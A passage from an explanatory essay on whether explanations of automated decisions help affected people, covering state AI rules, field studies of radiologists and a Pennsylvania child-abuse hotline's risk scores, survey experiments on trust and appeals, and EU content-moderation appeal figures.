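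That would extend the withdrawn federal circular's position from loans to jobs, housing and insurance. Businesses are resisting. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that a revised draft of 6 October still goes beyond the statute, and asks for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general has offered only to focus enforcement at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The statute requires him to adopt final rules by 1 January.

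Our loan applicant would gain less from either state's law than a job seeker would. Colorado accepts a lender's federal notice if it also contains what the state requires, so she may get the same letter with a few added sentences about the software and her right to a review. California's privacy law exempts much of the personal information that lenders handle under federal financial-privacy law. Lenders may also argue that federal law overrides state notice requirements for refusals based on credit reports. The provision quoted in Federal Register (2025) bars states from adding requirements on subjects that the FCRA's adverse-action rules already regulate.

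## Field studies and surveys of explanations in use

A law can require a lender to explain a refusal, but the explanation helps the applicant only if she can use it. Researchers observe people using decision systems at work, survey people about how they would react to a decision, and examine appeal records to see how some people actually responded.

### Who gets the explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). About 20 were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation methods, and the others described how organisations were using them. Most explanations went to the engineers who had built the models and wanted to find faults in them. Of the eight uses the paper describes in detail, five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and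 content moderators. None served the people affected by the models, and even the counterfactual explanations for a model about access to Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, went to engineers.

The interviewees had practical reasons for keeping explanations inside the organisation. Explanations often conflicted with what experts believed, sometimes because the model had learned an accidental pattern. Some organisations therefore had an expert check explanations before users saw them. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and some explanations could leak private data. Many organisations had never decided what they wanted an explanation for. An applicant can benefit from an explanation she never sees if it leads an engineer to remove a bad input, but she can't use it to contest the decision.

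These interviews are seven years old, and new legal duties have probably put more explanations in front of customers since. Most of the organisations already using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably keener on explanation than the average company. More recent work on operators is no more encouraging. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) concludes from literature reviews and fieldwork that explanation techniques haven't been effective for experts in practice. Experts often find them too technical or irrelevant to the task, and stop engaging with them.

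Researchers have paid even less attention to the people affected by AI. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no studies of how AI had affected people whose cases it helped to handle in the British justice system. The evaluations it reviewed mostly relied on staff reports of how much time they had saved and whether they liked the output.

### Radiologists with unexplained advice

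*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a field study of three radiology departments in a large American hospital. The departments used AI tools to diagnose breast and lung cancer and to estimate bone age. The tools gave no reasons for their results. In all three departments, the results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements, which left the radiologists less certain.

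Only the lung-cancer radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final diagnoses. They had developed what Lebovitz and colleagues call *AI interrogation practices*, ways of relating the AI's result to their own knowledge until they could reconcile the two. This took a lot of effort, and they were already overworked. Radiologists in the other two departments either ignored the AI or accepted its result without much reflection.

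So experts can use unexplained advice if they have the time and means to investigate it themselves. But the departments differed in their tools and tasks as well as their habits, and regular use of a tool isn't evidence of better diagnoses. The study also had no department with an explained tool, so we can't know from it whether explanations would have saved the lung-cancer radiologists work or just given them something else to check.

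### Risk scores at a child-abuse hotline

The best-studied workplace of this kind is a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners and their supervisors decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the software the hotline has used since August 2016, the first of its kind in child welfare. The software turns public records about a family into a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that the child will later be removed from home is 18 or higher, an investigation is "mandatory", although a supervisor can override this.

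After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had fed wrong inputs into some scores, often by recording a zero where the family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how workers treat bad advice. They analysed 11,802 reports and compared the score workers had seen with a recalculated one. The results were clearest for families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15.

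| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Share of reports that workers investigated | Share of investigations that led the agency to provide services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low because of wrong inputs | Almost 60% | More than half |
| All others | About 30% | 15% |

The workers saw similar scores for both groups, yet they investigated the families whose scores were too low about twice as often, and the investigators' findings suggest that this was usually the right decision. They did less well with scores that were too high. Workers investigated 66% of the families the tool flagged for a mandatory investigation, and still investigated 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

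The recalculated scores are an imperfect benchmark because some used information that changed as a case developed, such as who the suspected abuser was. Workers may therefore partly have agreed with scores that reflected later events. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered less than the fault.

The tool gave no explanations, but its users still caught many of its errors. They could open the family's records themselves, and many had done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think explanations could have either helped or hindered them. If the screen had listed "no past reports" for a family that had many, anyone who opened the file would have seen the error. But workers who saw a tidy list of factors might also have decided they didn't need to open the file.

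For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) later spent about 37 hours at the hotline with nine call screeners and four supervisors and saw how workers corrected the scores. In one case the score seemed high mainly because the tool had counted a father's record, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, workers suspected that separated parents were reporting each other out of spite. Such reports raised the score without any new danger to the child.

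The county had published documents about the tool online but deliberately told its own workers little, because it feared they would enter data to get the score they wanted. The workers tried to learn how the tool worked by betting on scores before running it. They also ran it with and without a particular relative to see what changed, which amounts to making their own counterfactual explanations. Much of what they worked out was right, but they believed that every extra person on a report raised the score, when having more children on it lowers the score. One screener said that the allegation had no effect, then added new allegations and watched the score rise. A worker who believes the allegation doesn't affect the score may adjust for it when the score already includes it.

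Better explanations would fix some of these mistakes, and the workers wanted them. One asked for the top three factors behind each score. But explanations wouldn't remove the pressure to comply. Workers knew that analysts at monthly meetings discussed how often workers overrode mandatory investigations, and some said they occasionally followed a score against their own judgement. Researchers who saw only the decisions would have counted this as trust in the tool. When workers used a comment box to report a score they thought was wrong, some got replies explaining why the score was right, and stopped commenting.

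Workers also told Kawakami and colleagues that they now disagreed with the tool less often. The error-catching that De-Arteaga and colleagues found comes from the tool's first 17 months, so it may overstate how well workers caught errors later. A tool can still do some good without explanations. Rittenhouse (2026) finds that this tool narrowed the gap between Black and White children in investigations and in removals from home, although the earlier study had found no significant change in disparities.

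### What explanations do to people who lose

People rarely see the systems used to make decisions about them, so researchers usually describe a decision and ask how people would react. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of 10 November 2026, reports the results of a study from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. In the study, 859 adults in the United Kingdom imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group got no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation.

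On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The release's title is too strong, because even with an explanation, emotional trust stayed below the scale's midpoint and people still leaned towards appealing.

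The two explanations had similar effects. Explaining the recommendation itself reduced the wish to appeal by 0.93 points, and describing how the AI works reduced it by 0.80, even though a litigant can't use that description to judge whether the AI made a mistake in her case. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. This share is uncertain because participants weren't randomly assigned to feel respected, but a polite letter with no reasons might have had much of the same effect.

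*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations together with other safeguards. The researchers asked 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. They randomly varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee checked cases where the system was unsure, and whether Kim could contest the result. The explanation gave the weight of each factor and the changes that would have led to approval.

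Explanations made people rate the information Kim received as fairer, and the chance to contest made them rate the procedure as fairer. A human check had no detectable effect on the procedure's rating. A one-point rise in the procedure's rating went with a rise of 0.87 in overall fairness, while a one-point rise in the information's rating went with a rise of 0.27. But a right to contest didn't convince people that Kim had a say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without that right. The rating rose to −0.81 when Kim could object and add information, and to −0.65 when a different person would decide again.

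People contesting a decision may want more help than a form and a deadline provide. Yurrita and others interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes about contesting decisions by public-sector AI. The interviewees asked for help making sense of a decision, support while contesting it, and clarity about who was responsible.

### Fewer appeals, for better or worse

Appeals could drop because people understand why the decision went against them, or because they have stopped looking for mistakes. Neither experiment can show which, because neither compared correct decisions with wrong ones.

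| Letter | Wrongly refused applicants who appeal (of 100) | Rightly refused applicants who appeal (of 900) | All appeals | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 | 10% |
| An explanation that helps people spot mistakes | 80 | 270 | 350 | 23% |
| An explanation that only reassures them | 35 | 315 | 350 | 10% |

Both explanations cut appeals by 30%, but the helpful one leaves 20 mistakes uncorrected and the reassuring one leaves 65, which is worse than giving no explanation. For an affected person, appropriate reliance means appealing wrong decisions and accepting right ones. An average score for trust or intention to appeal can't measure this, just as it can't measure an operator's appropriate reliance.

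An experiment could test whether explanations help people contest wrong decisions or lead them to acquiesce. Each participant would get a file about themselves and a loan refusal. In half the files, the refusal would rest on an error that the participant could discover, such as a default that belongs to somebody else. The researchers would randomly assign participants a faithful explanation, a general description of the system, a courteous letter without reasons, or no explanation. A good explanation should increase appeals against wrong refusals and reduce appeals against correct ones. If the courteous letter reduced both equally, that would be evidence of acquiescence. A real lender can't withhold explanations that the law requires, but it could compare two lawful versions and have somebody re-examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

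Lenders have little incentive to run this test. Both letters in the example prevent 150 appeals, but a lender that sends the reassuring letter has to reverse 45 fewer refusals than one that sends the helpful letter. A lender that judges its letters by customer satisfaction or the number of complaints will therefore tend to choose the wrong one, even if nobody intends to deceive. Our applicant with the namesake's default would be soothed by a letter about how carefully the bank tests its software, but it would not help her. She would get her loan if the letter named the default, although it would make her angry.

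*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes between letting people contest a court's decision to correct errors and doing so to respect their dignity. A court hardly respects a litigant by giving her a reassuring explanation that makes her less likely to notice its mistake, even if the explanation may seem to respect her dignity. The two aims needn't conflict, though. Kim's right to contest made the procedure seem fairer, so a decision maker that wants people's trust could try to earn it by making its decisions easier to challenge.

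### How often people appeal and win

The largest set of real appeals comes from social media and online shops. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, and to let them appeal. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms, which reversed 30%. Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

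These figures mix decisions made by software with decisions made by people, so they don't show how often automated decisions are wrong. They also can't show whether the stated reasons helped anyone win, because they don't compare users who got clear reasons with users who got vague ones.

The success rate of complaints varies widely by platform. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally of the platforms' own reports by the blogger Maynard, covers the second half of 2025. Platforms that disclosed results reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and disclosed no results. The large differences between platforms probably reflect what each company counts as a complaint, and how readily it gives way, more than how often it makes mistakes.

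Very few users take their complaints beyond the platform. Maynard counts 14,989 disputes submitted to independent bodies in those six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided. Complaining can also be risky. Platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", over 90% of them at YouTube.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions that this dispute body made between April 2025 and March 2026. The body disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could review, but most of those cases came from people who wanted a platform to take down somebody else's post. The rate was lower when users challenged action against themselves, at 52% for removal of their own content and 35% for suspension of their account, though the last figure comes from fewer than 150 cases.

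The centre made 72% of all its decisions by default, ruling for the user without reviewing the disputed content because the platform hadn't sent it. Users won 88% of the time if these defaults count as wins. Maynard's figure for independent bodies, 85.5%, may also include such defaults. But the centre's decisions aren't binding, so a user who wins by default can remain locked out of her account.

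A user whose own post is at issue can check a decision more easily than a refused borrower can. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed the removal of a nude photograph. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Facebook's rules require. Anyone with the photograph and the rule can check that decision, and the centre overturned it. In most suspension cases the centre had the rule but not the post, so it couldn't check the decision, just as the Houston teachers couldn't recalculate their scores, and a clearer statement of reasons wouldn't have helped.

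### Who is missing from the figures

People choose whether to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed can differ from the share of decisions that are wrong. In the lender example, 10% of refusals were mistaken in both cases, but 10% or 23% of appeals succeeded, depending on who appealed. Real appellants may be those with the strongest cases, or those with the most time, confidence and command of the language. A human rights organisation supported the 171 French drivers whose complaints led to Uber's fine.

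Organisations also choose whether to let researchers study them. Both teams that studied the Pennsylvania hotline praise the county for its unusual openness, and an agency with more to hide would be less likely to share records of a fault in its software. The survey participants had little at stake, and those who read about Kim typically spent under eight minutes on the whole task. Somebody who had lost the chance to buy a house might study every line of the letter, or be too upset to read it.

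The hotline records avoid part of this problem because they include families whether or not anybody complained about the decision. But the county learned whether a family needed help mainly by investigating it. If workers wrongly trusted a low score and closed the report, the county wouldn't discover the mistake unless somebody called about the same child again.
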